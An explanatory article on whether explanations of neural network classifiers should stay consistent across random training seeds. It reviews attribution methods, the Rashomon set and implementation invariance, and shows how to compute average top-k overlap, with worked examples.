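# Consistency of feature relevance across random initialisations as a reason to trust explanations of neural network classifiers

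## What does it mean for an explanation to be consistent across random initialisations?

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a text or an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. People cannot interpret these weights directly, so researchers have built attribution methods, which score each feature of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) for its part in one prediction. Because training involves chance, including in the weights' initial values, training the same network twice on the same data usually produces two networks that are about equally accurate but not identical. Explanations are consistent across random initialisations to the degree that an attribution method picks out the same features in both networks.

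A classifier's explanation for the same text may change when the classifier is retrained with different randomness. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained the French language model CamemBERT 200 times to tell news reports from opinion pieces, changing only the random element. They then compared the scores that an attribution method gave to the words and punctuation in a short passage about a motion from a socialist opposition. The copies they compared all correctly labelled the passage as news. In two of them, the high scores fell on punctuation, quotation marks and conjunctions. In another, they fell on nouns for political actors, namely the parties, the government and the European Union. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one copy to another, since the best 100 of the 200 scored between 95.4 and 96.6 per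 cent, and differences that small are not statistically significant on 1,000 test articles. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would therefore suppose that the network relies on punctuation or on subject matter, depending on which copy it came from.

### What a random seed fixes

Training starts from largely arbitrary weights and improves them in many small steps. At each step, the program measures the error of the current outputs on a batch of examples and shifts the weights in the direction that reduces it. One complete execution of this procedure is a training run. The random choices in a run come from a pseudo-random number generator, whose output is fully determined by one starting number, the random seed. Bogaert and colleagues point out that there is no way to identify a good seed in advance. This makes the seed an unusually good thing to vary, because no one can defend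 a result by arguing that its seed was a better choice than another.

A seed usually fixes the starting weights (the random initialisation proper), the order in which the training examples arrive, and the pattern of dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at every training step, 10 per cent of them in the CamemBERT experiment, to discourage the network from memorising its training examples. A study that simply changes the seed therefore changes more than the random initialisation. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated these sources of variation. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only the starting weights, only the data order or only the dropout pattern varied, and a further pool in which all three varied together. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree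 to Disagree*, instead changed the dropout rate, the share of units switched off, which alters the training procedure itself as well as its random variation.

In text classification, random initialisation often sets only a small part of the network's starting weights. People usually take an encoder, a large network already trained on a large amount of text to turn words into vectors, and add a classification head, a layer or two that turns those vectors into a class. With CamemBERT, which has 110 million parameters, every run starts with the same encoder, and only the head starts from random weights. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, likewise drew new starting weights only for the layers on top of the encoder.

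Runs that start with the same encoder can still end with different ones if they fine-tune it, which means adjusting its weights along with those of the head. Differences in the initial head and the data order can then lead to different encoder weights. If the encoder is frozen, the runs differ only in the head. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert used both arrangements in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, and a consistency figure means little unless the reader knows which arrangement produced it.

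### How attribution methods arrive at their scores

An attribution method takes a model, an input and usually the predicted class, and returns a relevance score for each feature. The scores for an input form its relevance map, and the k features with the highest scores form its top-k set. Methods differ in how they define a feature's contribution to the prediction.

Gradient saliency scores a feature's relevance by the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that feature, so a feature ranks high if a tiny change in it would change the output a lot. For text, the network receives each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long vector, so the gradient for each token is also a vector. Zafar and colleagues reduced this gradient to a single number by taking its length.

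Gradients can differ a lot between very similar inputs, so SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. At the default noise level, Zafar and colleagues got scores almost identical to those from plain saliency, so they also tried larger amounts of noise.

Integrated Gradients addresses another weakness. Where the output has already levelled off, the gradient at the input may be close to zero even for a feature that matters a great deal. The method therefore compares the input $x$ with an uninformative baseline $x'$, such as a black image or a row of "unknown word" tokens, and accumulates the gradient of the class score $F$ along the straight line between them:

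$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. In practice, programs approximate the integral by a sum, and Zafar and colleagues used 50 steps in their experiments. The result depends on the choice of baseline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from a network's output to its input. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, under rules that keep the total constant from layer to layer. Several sets of rules exist, and researchers have had to adapt them to transformers.

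The remaining methods need only the model's outputs. Occlusion replaces one feature or image patch with a neutral filler, reruns the model, and takes the drop in the class score as the relevance of what it replaced. This can miss features that can substitute for each other, because if either of two words is enough for the label, hiding one changes nothing.

SHAP handles such cases with the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is its average contribution to the output when it is added to each possible set of the other features. The number of sets doubles with each additional feature, so the common version, KernelSHAP, estimates the average from a sample of them. Zafar and colleagues used 2L + 2,048 sets for a text of L tokens.

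LIME also hides random groups of features and records the outputs. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to altered copies closer to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as relevance scores.

### The criterion

An explanation of a prediction is consistent across random initialisations to the extent that models trained with different seeds yield the same relevant features for that input. The architecture, training data, training settings and attribution method stay the same, and the comparison covers only models of equal accuracy and inputs that they all label alike. Under this criterion, the more consistent an explanation is, the more it should be trusted. The usual measure is top-k overlap, the share of the k most relevant features that two models have in common, averaged over pairs of models.

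Zafar and colleagues compared two models that differed only in the starting weights of their heads. Both classified a sentence about a "suspense yarn" as positive. According to gradient saliency, the six most relevant tokens were *substance*, *rather*, *at*, *yarn*, *coloring* and *movie* for one model, and *heart*, *suspense*, *at*, *yarn* and the two halves of *deftly* for the other. The lists share only *yarn* and the preposition *at*. For another sentence from the same dataset, about an "infectious cultural fable", the top five tokens were the same for both models. Consistency can thus vary a good deal between inputs, and an average for the whole classifier may hide this variation.

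The two models need similar accuracy because, if one were clearly more accurate, its explanation would deserve more attention and disagreement with the worse model would matter less. They also need to give the same label, since nobody would expect explanations of different predictions to match. These conditions are much weaker than functional equivalence, which would require the same output for every possible input. Zafar and colleagues call their pairs almost functionally equivalent because the two models gave the same label to between 88 and 98 per cent of test inputs, depending on the dataset and encoder. That standard is looser and doesn't cover inputs outside the test set.

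Watson and colleagues, who worked partly on chest X-rays, argue for the criterion on the grounds that users do not expect an explanation to change because of an incremental update to the model. If a hospital retrained its classifier on the same data and accuracy did not change, its staff would be surprised to find the explanations highlighting a different part of the lung. Watson and colleagues also treat consistent explanations as a sign that the model is robust. This is separate from whether the explanations are accurate, because an explanation might accurately describe a fragile model. The criterion also assumes that explanations ought to agree after retraining, which is still an open question.

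### What else goes by the name of stability

Researchers use "stability", "robustness" and "consistency" for several properties, so the term alone does not show which one they measured. It is safer to ask what changed between the two explanations being compared.

Researchers often test an explanation's stability by slightly altering an image or text, keeping the model fixed, and checking whether the relevance map stays much the same. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) call this property continuity in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations. Some measures of continuity divide the distance between two explanations by the distance between the two inputs (*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, 2026). Explanations can score well on continuity and still differ across seeds, because two retrained networks may each respond smoothly to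 small changes in the input while relying on different words.

Other studies vary the attribution method and keep the model and input fixed. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) proposes to count an explanation as robust only if different methods with the same purpose produce it. It also proposes that distinct models should receive distinct explanations. This is in tension with consistency across seeds, because two retrained networks are distinct models, so on a strict reading their explanations ought to differ. The paper does allow a version in which similar models receive similar explanations. Whether that version supports consistency across seeds depends on whether equal accuracy makes two networks similar enough. Top-k overlap can measure agreement between methods or between seeds, so two papers may report the same statistic about different things.

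Finally, the model and input may stay fixed while only the random numbers inside the attribution method change. KernelSHAP and LIME use random samples, so they can give different scores when run twice on the same input and model. Dembinsky and colleagues reserve the word "consistency" for this repeatability, and note that it matters only for methods with a random component. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) instead uses the word for a property tested by comparing models with different initialisations or data orders.

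A study of how training seeds affect explanations has to exclude, or at least measure, variation from the explanation method itself. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, used LRP, which is deterministic, so any difference between their explanations must come from the training. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) measures both sources of variation on data from four online courses, with five seeds for the network and five for the explanation method. The importance of individual features varied considerably from network to network.

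### Faithfulness, plausibility and the Rashomon set

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model uses to reach its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a text generator that has learned from human-written explanations to justify a model's decisions. Its justifications may be persuasive, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model decided. In the CamemBERT case, many readers would probably find the political nouns a more sensible basis for a label than the commas, but that is a judgement of plausibility. It doesn't establish whether either map is faithful to its own network, and both may be.

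Researchers can ask people whether an explanation is plausible, but faithfulness is harder to establish because no one can read a network's decision process directly and compare the explanation with it. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as deleting the most relevant words and seeing how soon the label changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. Consistency across seeds is appealing largely because anyone with enough computing time can calculate it without knowing the right explanation.

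Networks retrained from different random initialisations are one case of what Breiman (2001) called the "Rashomon Effect", the existence of many different models with about the same minimum error. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest illustration was a regression that uses the best five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them, and many may fit almost equally well. Of the three equations he gave as an example, two share one variable and the other pairs share none. He also trained a small neural network on simple three-dimensional data 100 times, starting from small random weights each time. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, and each gave a different picture of the data. This experiment tested the effect of random initialisation before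 today's attribution methods existed.

Later authors turned the effect into a set with a definite boundary. For a family of models $\mathcal{F}$, an error measure $L$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, Apicella and colleagues write the Rashomon set as

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \,\}$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest error that any model in the family achieves. If the best model is right 96 per cent of the time and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model in the family with an accuracy of at least 95 per cent belongs. Definitions vary with the purpose of a study, as *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) observes: some measure error on the training data and others on data that the model has not seen.

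No one can list every neural network that performs nearly as well as the best one. Apicella and colleagues instead train a pool of 100 networks and keep those that perform within a set tolerance of the best in the pool. Changing the seed samples only the good models that a particular training procedure tends to reach, so agreement among them does not rule out an equally accurate network that relies on other features.

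*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, and that another training run could have produced an equally good model with entirely different internal workings.

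## Should explanations agree when a model is retrained?

There are three main arguments that explanations should agree when a model is retrained. In the first, agreement follows from a rule that any attribution method ought to obey. The second is based on the position of a user who keeps being given different reasons, and the third on the arbitrariness of choosing one seed among many. The first has the strongest conclusion, since it would make disagreement between seeds an error, but one of its premises is false for nearly all retrained networks.

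### The argument from implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, where they also proposed implementation invariance, the rule that any two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must receive identical attributions. They reasoned that attribution divides the credit for an output among the input features, a task defined without reference to how the network computes that output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states more formally that attributions may depend only on the mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs. Otherwise they could carry information about the architecture.

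Functionally equivalent networks are easy to construct. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. Similarly, if a network has more freedom than it needs to represent a function, several settings of the weights will produce that function, and the random initialisation may decide which of them training reaches. Sundararajan and colleagues described this second case and thought it undesirable for attributions to differ for such a reason.

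Applied to retraining, the argument runs as follows:

1. Functionally equivalent networks should receive identical attributions.
2. Networks that differ only in their random seed are functionally equivalent.
3. Therefore, networks that differ only in their random seed should receive identical attributions.

Zafar and colleagues reasoned this way when they presented their comparison of two initialisations as a practical test of the rule. Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) reasoned similarly in *EXCODER*, a study of time series classifiers. They trained each model with five seeds, treated the resulting models as functionally equivalent, and measured "implementation invariance" by how similar their relevance scores were. LIME's scores varied least across seeds, while those of gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients varied more.

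That ranking is odd, because gradients and Integrated Gradients provably satisfy implementation invariance. Both depend only on the derivatives of the function, which are the same however a network computes it. If Integrated Gradients gives different scores for two networks with the same baseline, then the networks compute different functions, and premise 2 is false of them. This holds strictly only when the method takes derivatives with respect to the raw input. In text classifiers it usually takes them with respect to token vectors, which training can alter without changing the function from text to label. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that LRP can violate implementation invariance, so its relevance maps could in principle differ even between networks that compute the same function.

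### Equal accuracy is not equivalence

Accuracy measures how many answers are right, but not which ones. Two classifiers that each label 86 per cent of images correctly will disagree on 28 per cent of them if they make their mistakes on entirely different images. In the experiments by Apicella and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the networks averaged about 86 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the near-best networks gave different labels, so these networks clearly do not all compute the same function. This measure of disagreement is strict, since an image counts even if only one network in a pool of up to 100 labels it differently.

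The criterion compares explanations only on inputs where the two models give the same label. The models are still different functions that happen to agree on those inputs.

Agreement on every label does not guarantee that explanations agree. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that two binary classifiers can assign the same label to every input and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. Suppose a classifier approves an application when its score is positive. A second classifier can be built from any other smooth function with values between −1 and 1, by adding 2 wherever the first classifier approves and subtracting 2 wherever it refuses. The two scores then have the same sign everywhere, so all the labels match. Adding a constant does not change a slope, so the second classifier has the gradients of the unrelated function,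 except in a thin strip along the boundary where the pieces have to join.

The theorem shows that such pairs exist but doesn't show that training produces them. However, Black and colleagues found something similar in practice. On German Credit, a dataset for predicting credit risk, models of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features.

### Two features that carry the same information

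Two models can agree on all the data and have explanations that share nothing, yet are both correct. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) considered a model with two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are always equal in the data. Half of the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), and the model outputs $x_1$. They used the example to settle a dispute about Shapley values, but adding a second model that outputs $x_2$ makes it a test of consistency. The two models give the same output in every case, but a correct explanation would attribute the first model's output only to $x_1$ and the second's only to $x_2$.

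| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Share of the data | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | half | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | half | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | none | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | none | 0 | 1 |

A and B give the same outputs on any test set from the same source. But a faithful explanation of A must give $x_2$ no credit, because changing $x_2$ never changes A's output, and a faithful explanation of B must give $x_1$ none. For the input (1, 1), both models output 1 and their average output is 1/2, so each model's Shapley scores must sum to 1/2. The marginal Shapley value, which Janzing and colleagues recommend, gives scores of (1/2, 0) for A and (0, 1/2) for B. With k = 1, the top-k overlap is zero. Both explanations are faithful, and the difference between them is useful because it shows that the models' outputs will differ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

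Switching from the marginal to the conditional version of SHAP makes the explanations agree. The marginal version fills in an unknown feature from its overall distribution. The conditional version, specified in the original theory behind SHAP, fills it in from its distribution given the features already known. Knowing that $x_2 = 1$ then reveals that $x_1 = 1$, which raises A's expected output from 1/2 to 1. So $x_2$ contributes 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after $x_1$, and its Shapley value is the average, 1/4. Both models now get the same explanation, (1/4, 1/4), but half of the credit in each goes to a feature that the model ignores.

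Near-duplicates are not rare in practice, though exact duplicates may be. Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy in text as one cause of the disagreement they found, since a favourable film review usually contains several words of praise and any of them may be enough for the label. The consequences can be more serious in medicine. Watson and colleagues describe classifiers that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to recognise, among other things, a metal token that radiologists place in the picture. The token indicated which hospital the image came from, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. Suppose one seed produced a network that relied on the token and another produced one that relied on the lungs. The two might agree on most images from those hospitals but diverge at a new one, so anyone choosing between them would want their explanations to differ.

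### Do models that predict alike reason alike?

A defender of the criterion could reply that A and B are contrived, and that models with the same predictions normally reach them in the same way. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg identified this as an assumption behind much of the research on faithfulness. In their formulation, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. On this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg left open whether the assumption is sound.

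The "if and only if" combines two claims. The first, that models with the same reasoning process make the same predictions, is hard to deny. But the conclusion about unfaithful methods depends on the second, that models with the same predictions share a reasoning process. A and B are a counterexample if "the same predictions" means the same predictions on the available data. If it means the same outputs for every possible input, A and B are no longer a counterexample, but the assumption also doesn't apply to most retrained networks, because their outputs differ on some inputs.

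The converse is doubtful even for models with identical outputs everywhere. Two programs may sort any list correctly using different procedures. Bogaert and colleagues report a similar objection to implementation invariance, that two different algorithms may well reach the same solution. The objection has more force against descriptions of a network's internal steps, which ought to differ between such algorithms, than against relevance scores. Relevance scores concern only how the output depends on the input, which is the same for both algorithms, so implementation invariance is a reasonable rule for them even if Jacovi and Goldberg's assumption is false.

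If models that predict alike can reason differently, disagreement between their explanations does not prove that the explanation method is unfaithful. Agreement is also weaker evidence that the method is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* notes that, in theory, an explanation shared by every model capable of mimicking a set of decisions could count as faithful, but this inference assumes that models that predict alike also reason alike.

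A weaker assumption might still hold, that networks from the same training procedure that predict alike usually rely on similar features. Wide disagreement between their explanations would then be a reason to look more closely at the method. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing, and to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or region of the input space. But the assumption that such networks usually rely on similar features is empirical, and needs evidence for each kind of network and data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) treats differing explanations of the same prediction as raising the question of faithfulness, and Loncour and colleagues name the link between seed sensitivity and faithfulness as a main open question.

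### Acting on a reason that changes

Watson and colleagues' argument from users' expectations does not require the models to be equivalent. For example, a lender's classifier turns down an applicant, mainly because of her credit card debt. The lender retrains the classifier on the same data, and it turns her down again, now mainly because she has not been in her job for long. Nothing about her has changed, and the new model is no more accurate. She seems to have no good grounds for acting on either reason.

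Whether that is true depends on which model assesses her next application. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, simulated this situation with a model of loan defaults. Each applicant changed up to ten features, in order of their relevance scores, by setting them to the average. The predicted risk fell far more when the ranking came from marginal Shapley values, which give relevance only to features that the model uses, than when it came from conditional ones. A faithful explanation of a single model is therefore a good reason to act, provided the same model makes the next decision. If the lender retrains the model while the applicant is paying off her card, the advice may be out of date when she reapplies.

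She would be right to complain about that, but the lender would be at fault, because its reasons for refusing people depend on a random number. More consistent explanations would not help her if the models still used different features. The argument is therefore a good reason to want models that rely on the same features after retraining, but a weaker reason to distrust an explanation when they do not.

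Bogaert and colleagues make the remaining argument, which is about arbitrariness. They accept that different algorithms can reach the same solution, and that explaining one of them may then be enough. But they argue that when the trained model depends on chance, researchers must check that the distribution of explanations across seeds is sufficiently far from uniform. If it were uniform, every possible explanation would be equally likely, so choosing one over another would be arbitrary. They ask researchers to describe how explanations vary across seeds, but do not claim that variation is always a defect.

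The distribution of explanations across seeds can be far from uniform and still leave an arbitrary choice. Suppose a classifier has 30 features, two of which, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are duplicates. Half of the seeds produce model A, which relies on $x_1$, and the other half produce model B, which relies on $x_2$. The explanations are informative because they concentrate on two of the 30 features, but chance still determines which of the two a user is told about. Only the choice of model is arbitrary. Once someone has chosen A, a relevance map that ranked $x_2$ first would be wrong, however many other seeds would have produced B.

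### Explaining a model and learning about the data

Much of the disagreement over the criterion arises because people want explanations for two purposes. Sometimes they want to know how a particular model reaches its decisions, for instance to check whether it is fair, and sometimes they use the model only to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues call the first kind of explanation "true to the model" and the second "true to the data".

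In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand are mainly interested in using explanations to learn about the world. Doctors may know how patients responded to a therapy but not which features of their tissue samples predict the response. If a network can learn to predict it, a relevance map might reveal those features. Woerl and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of influence on the map. Intrinsic influences belong to the phenomenon itself, such as a real connection between the shape of certain cells and the outcome. Extrinsic influences, including the architecture, the training scheme and the random initialisation, are unrelated to the phenomenon. They point out that a method that ignores a network's internal workings is still subject to extrinsic influences, because the initialisation helps determine which function the network learns.

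The case for consistency is very strong when relevance maps are used to learn about a tumour. The tumour is not affected by the classifier's random seed. If changing the seed changes which cells a map highlights, that change carries no information about the tumour, and a researcher who reports the map from a single network is partly reporting an effect of the seed. This argument holds whether or not the networks are functionally equivalent, and even if each map is perfectly faithful to its own network.

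Explanations can disagree even when the models are highly accurate. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared SHAP's feature rankings across the ten best-performing models for each of 81 datasets and found substantial disagreement for a nontrivial subset of features. It concludes that the explanation of a highly accurate model may reflect only one of many mechanisms compatible with the data.

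An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that the two purposes can favour different methods. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to select a few features from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional Shapley values, which share credit among correlated features, recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did. Sharing credit had made the loan explanations less useful, but it helped here because a gene that the model ignored might still affect the drug response.

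Averaging over seeds can have the same effect. Woerl and colleagues propose training many networks and averaging their relevance maps to reduce the influence of any one initialisation. If half of the seeds in the duplicated-feature example lead to A and half to B, the mean of their marginal scores is (1/4, 1/4), which is what the conditional version gives for either model alone. This mean is a fair description of the data, since both features predict the outcome equally well, but it is false as an explanation of A.

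Consistency is still necessary but not sufficient for learning about the data, because networks with different seeds share their dataset and architecture. If the metal token were the easiest clue to pneumonia, networks trained from every seed might rely on it, and their relevance maps would agree on a feature that has nothing to do with the disease.

### What defenders can say about explaining a single model

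When the purpose is to explain one model, explanations may differ across seeds because the trained models themselves differ, so low overlap alone does not count against an explanation. Defenders of the consistency criterion do have some good replies.

One reply is that most users want an explanation of a label, not of a score. An applicant learns that the lender has refused her, not that her score was −1.7. If only the label counts as the output, the two classifiers in the theorem by Black and colleagues are functionally equivalent, and gradient saliency violates implementation invariance by giving them different explanations. On this view the variation is a fault in the method, which reports slopes that make no difference to any decision. The reply works only for models that assign the same labels everywhere, so it does not apply to A and B, which give different labels to (1, 0). But it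 shows that disagreement between faithful descriptions of the scores may not matter to someone who asked about the decision.

Another reply is that most people who ask what a model relies on do so because they want to know whether they can depend on it. Watson and colleagues, who take consistency as a sign of robustness, worry that networks whose explanations change with the seed may be relying on spurious correlations. That is a doubt about the model rather than the explanation, but comparing explanations across seeds can still help the model's user decide what to test. Someone who had trained only A would see a perfect test score and a sensible explanation, and would have little reason to ask what happens when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. If they also trained B and found that it relies on the other feature, they would know to test inputs where the two features differ before using either model.

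## How is the average top-k overlap between models computed?

Researchers compute the mean pairwise overlap between models as follows:

1. Train M models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed.
2. Keep the models of comparable accuracy. If some drop out, M from here on means the number kept.
3. Keep the inputs to which the compared models give the same label.
4. Compute a relevance map for each input and each model, using one attribution method throughout.
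5. Take the top-k set from each map.
6. For each of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs of models, count the features that the two sets share and divide by k.
7. Average the results over pairs and inputs.

Apicella and colleagues write the overlap of models $i$ and $j$ on an input $x$ as

$$S_k\big(R_i(x), R_j(x)\big) = \frac{|\,I_k(R_i(x)) \cap I_k(R_j(x))\,|}{k}$$

where $R_i(x)$ is the relevance map of model $i$ and $I_k$ is the set of positions of its k highest scores. The result is 1 if both models have the same top k features, in any order, and 0 if they have none in common. When all M models give $x$ the same label, the average over pairs is

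$$\bar S_k(x) = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} S_k\big(R_i(x), R_j(x)\big)$$

Averages of this kind predate the study of seeds. Statisticians use them to check feature selection, the choice of a small set of variables for a model. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes averaging over pairs as the most widely used approach in that field, where the selected features usually vary because the sample of data changes.

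The formula uses the scores only to select which features are in the set. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as disagreement between explanations. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical information they used, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Krishna and colleagues therefore proposed almost the same formula, called "feature agreement", to compare different attribution methods on one model.

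### Which models to keep

The simplest rule is to keep every model whose accuracy is within a fixed tolerance of the best. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, varied only the starting weights and used a tolerance of 5 per cent. This removed at most one of the 100 networks trained on each of two tabular datasets, but 49 of the 100 trained on a small set of radar signals. Apicella and colleagues repeated their analysis with ten tolerances, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

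Bogaert and colleagues use a statistical test instead. They take the best accuracy in a group of models, $a$, and the worst, $b$, and calculate

$$z = \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}, \qquad p = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

where $n$ is the number of test texts. The denominator estimates how much an accuracy would vary by chance on a test set of that size. If z is above 1.96, the gap is significant and the group is too mixed. Their 200 CamemBERT models ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 per cent on 1,000 test articles, which gives a z of about 5. The best 100, which start at 95.4 per cent, give 1.94, so they only just count as equivalent.

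Whether models count as "equivalent" here depends on the size of the test set as well as on the models. At this level of accuracy, the allowed gap is about 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 articles and would be only about 0.4 with 10,000. Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that one can always train more models until enough pass, though this takes more computation. Their formula is also stricter than the textbook test for two independent proportions, which has 2/n in place of 1/n because both accuracies are uncertain. With 1,000 articles, the textbook test would allow a gap of about 1.7 points.

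### Which inputs to keep

Bogaert and colleagues keep only texts that every model puts in the same class. They first called these texts "concordant" and later, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, "compatible". Loncour and colleagues still used this rule in 2026, again with 100 equivalent models chosen from 200. Apicella and colleagues, like Müller and colleagues, instead compare each pair of models on the inputs that those two models label the same way.

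The difference is large when there are many models. Suppose 99 of 100 networks label a photograph as a cat and one labels it as a dog. Requiring unanimity discards the photograph, while checking pair by pair discards only the 99 pairs that include the odd network and keeps the other 4,851. Adding a model can shrink the unanimous sample but never enlarge it. The disagreements that Apicella and colleagues found suggest that requiring unanimity could discard up to half of the CIFAR-10 test images, but typically less than a fifth of those in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

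The inputs that every model labels the same way are also unlikely to be typical, because they tend to be fairly easy to classify. If explanations agree more on easy inputs, which seems likely, then averaging over only these inputs makes a classifier look more consistent than it is on the whole test set. The advantage of requiring unanimity is that every pair of models is compared on the same inputs.

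With the pairwise rule, each pair of models has its own sample of inputs, so the result depends on the order of averaging. If one pair agrees on the labels of 90 inputs, with a mean overlap of 0.7, and another agrees on 60, with a mean overlap of 0.5, averaging within each pair first, as Müller and colleagues do, gives 0.6. Pooling all 150 comparisons gives 0.62, because the pair that agrees more often has more weight. The pairwise rule also includes pairs of models that agree on a wrong label. For texts on which the models are nearly unanimous, Bogaert and colleagues suggest analysing the models that chose "news" and those that chose "opinion" separately.

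Some networks output a number rather than a class, so there is no label to match. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each image, they compared all 45 pairs of ten networks. The networks were also trained on different images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the seed.

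### A worked example

Four models, A to D, give the same label to an input with ten features. With k = 3, their top-k sets are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 3}.

| Pair | Shared features | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 2 | 2/3 |
| A and C | 1, 3 | 2/3 |
| A and D | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1/3 |
| B and D | 1, 2 | 2/3 |
| C and D | 1, 3 | 2/3 |

The six overlaps add up to 4, so the mean pairwise overlap is 4/6, or 0.667. Whether 0.667 is high depends partly on how much overlap chance alone would produce.

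There is a way to get the same number without comparing any pairs. Let $h_f$ be the number of models that have feature $f$ in their top-k set. Those models form $h_f(h_f-1)/2$ pairs, and each of these pairs shares the feature. Adding this up over all features gives the total number of shared features, so

$$\bar S_k = \frac{\sum_f h_f(h_f-1)/2}{k \cdot M(M-1)/2}$$

In the example, feature 1 is in four sets, features 2 and 3 are in three each, and features 4 and 5 are in one each. The numerator is 6 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 12, the denominator is 3 × 6 = 18, and the result is again 0.667.

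*On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) proves a more general version that also covers sets of different sizes. Each feature is scored 1 for every model that selects it and 0 for every model that does not, and each feature's scores have a sample variance. The average number of features that two sets share equals the average set size minus the sum of these variances, so the sum measures how much the models disagree. Here features 2 to 5 each have a variance of 1/4 and the others have a variance of 0, so two sets share 3 − 1 = 2 features on average.

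The shortcut saves a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. For 100 models, a program goes through 100 sets per input instead of 4,950 pairs. If the models disagree about the label, the program has to count separately within each group of models that chose the same label, then add up the numerators and the denominators.

The number of models that have each feature in their top k is also worth publishing, because different counts can give the same mean overlap. Apicella and colleagues recommend that anyone who averages explanations over several models also report a measure of uncertainty, such as how often each feature enters the top k. If the four sets were {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, every pair would share two features and the mean would still be 0.667, but no feature would be in all four sets, whereas feature 1 is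 in all four in the original example.

### Converting between overlap and Jaccard similarity

Many papers report Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union, which divides the number of shared features by the number of features in either set. Two sets of k features that share $c$ of them contain $2k-c$ different features between them. With overlap $o = c/k$, this gives

$$J = \frac{c}{2k-c} = \frac{o}{2-o}$$

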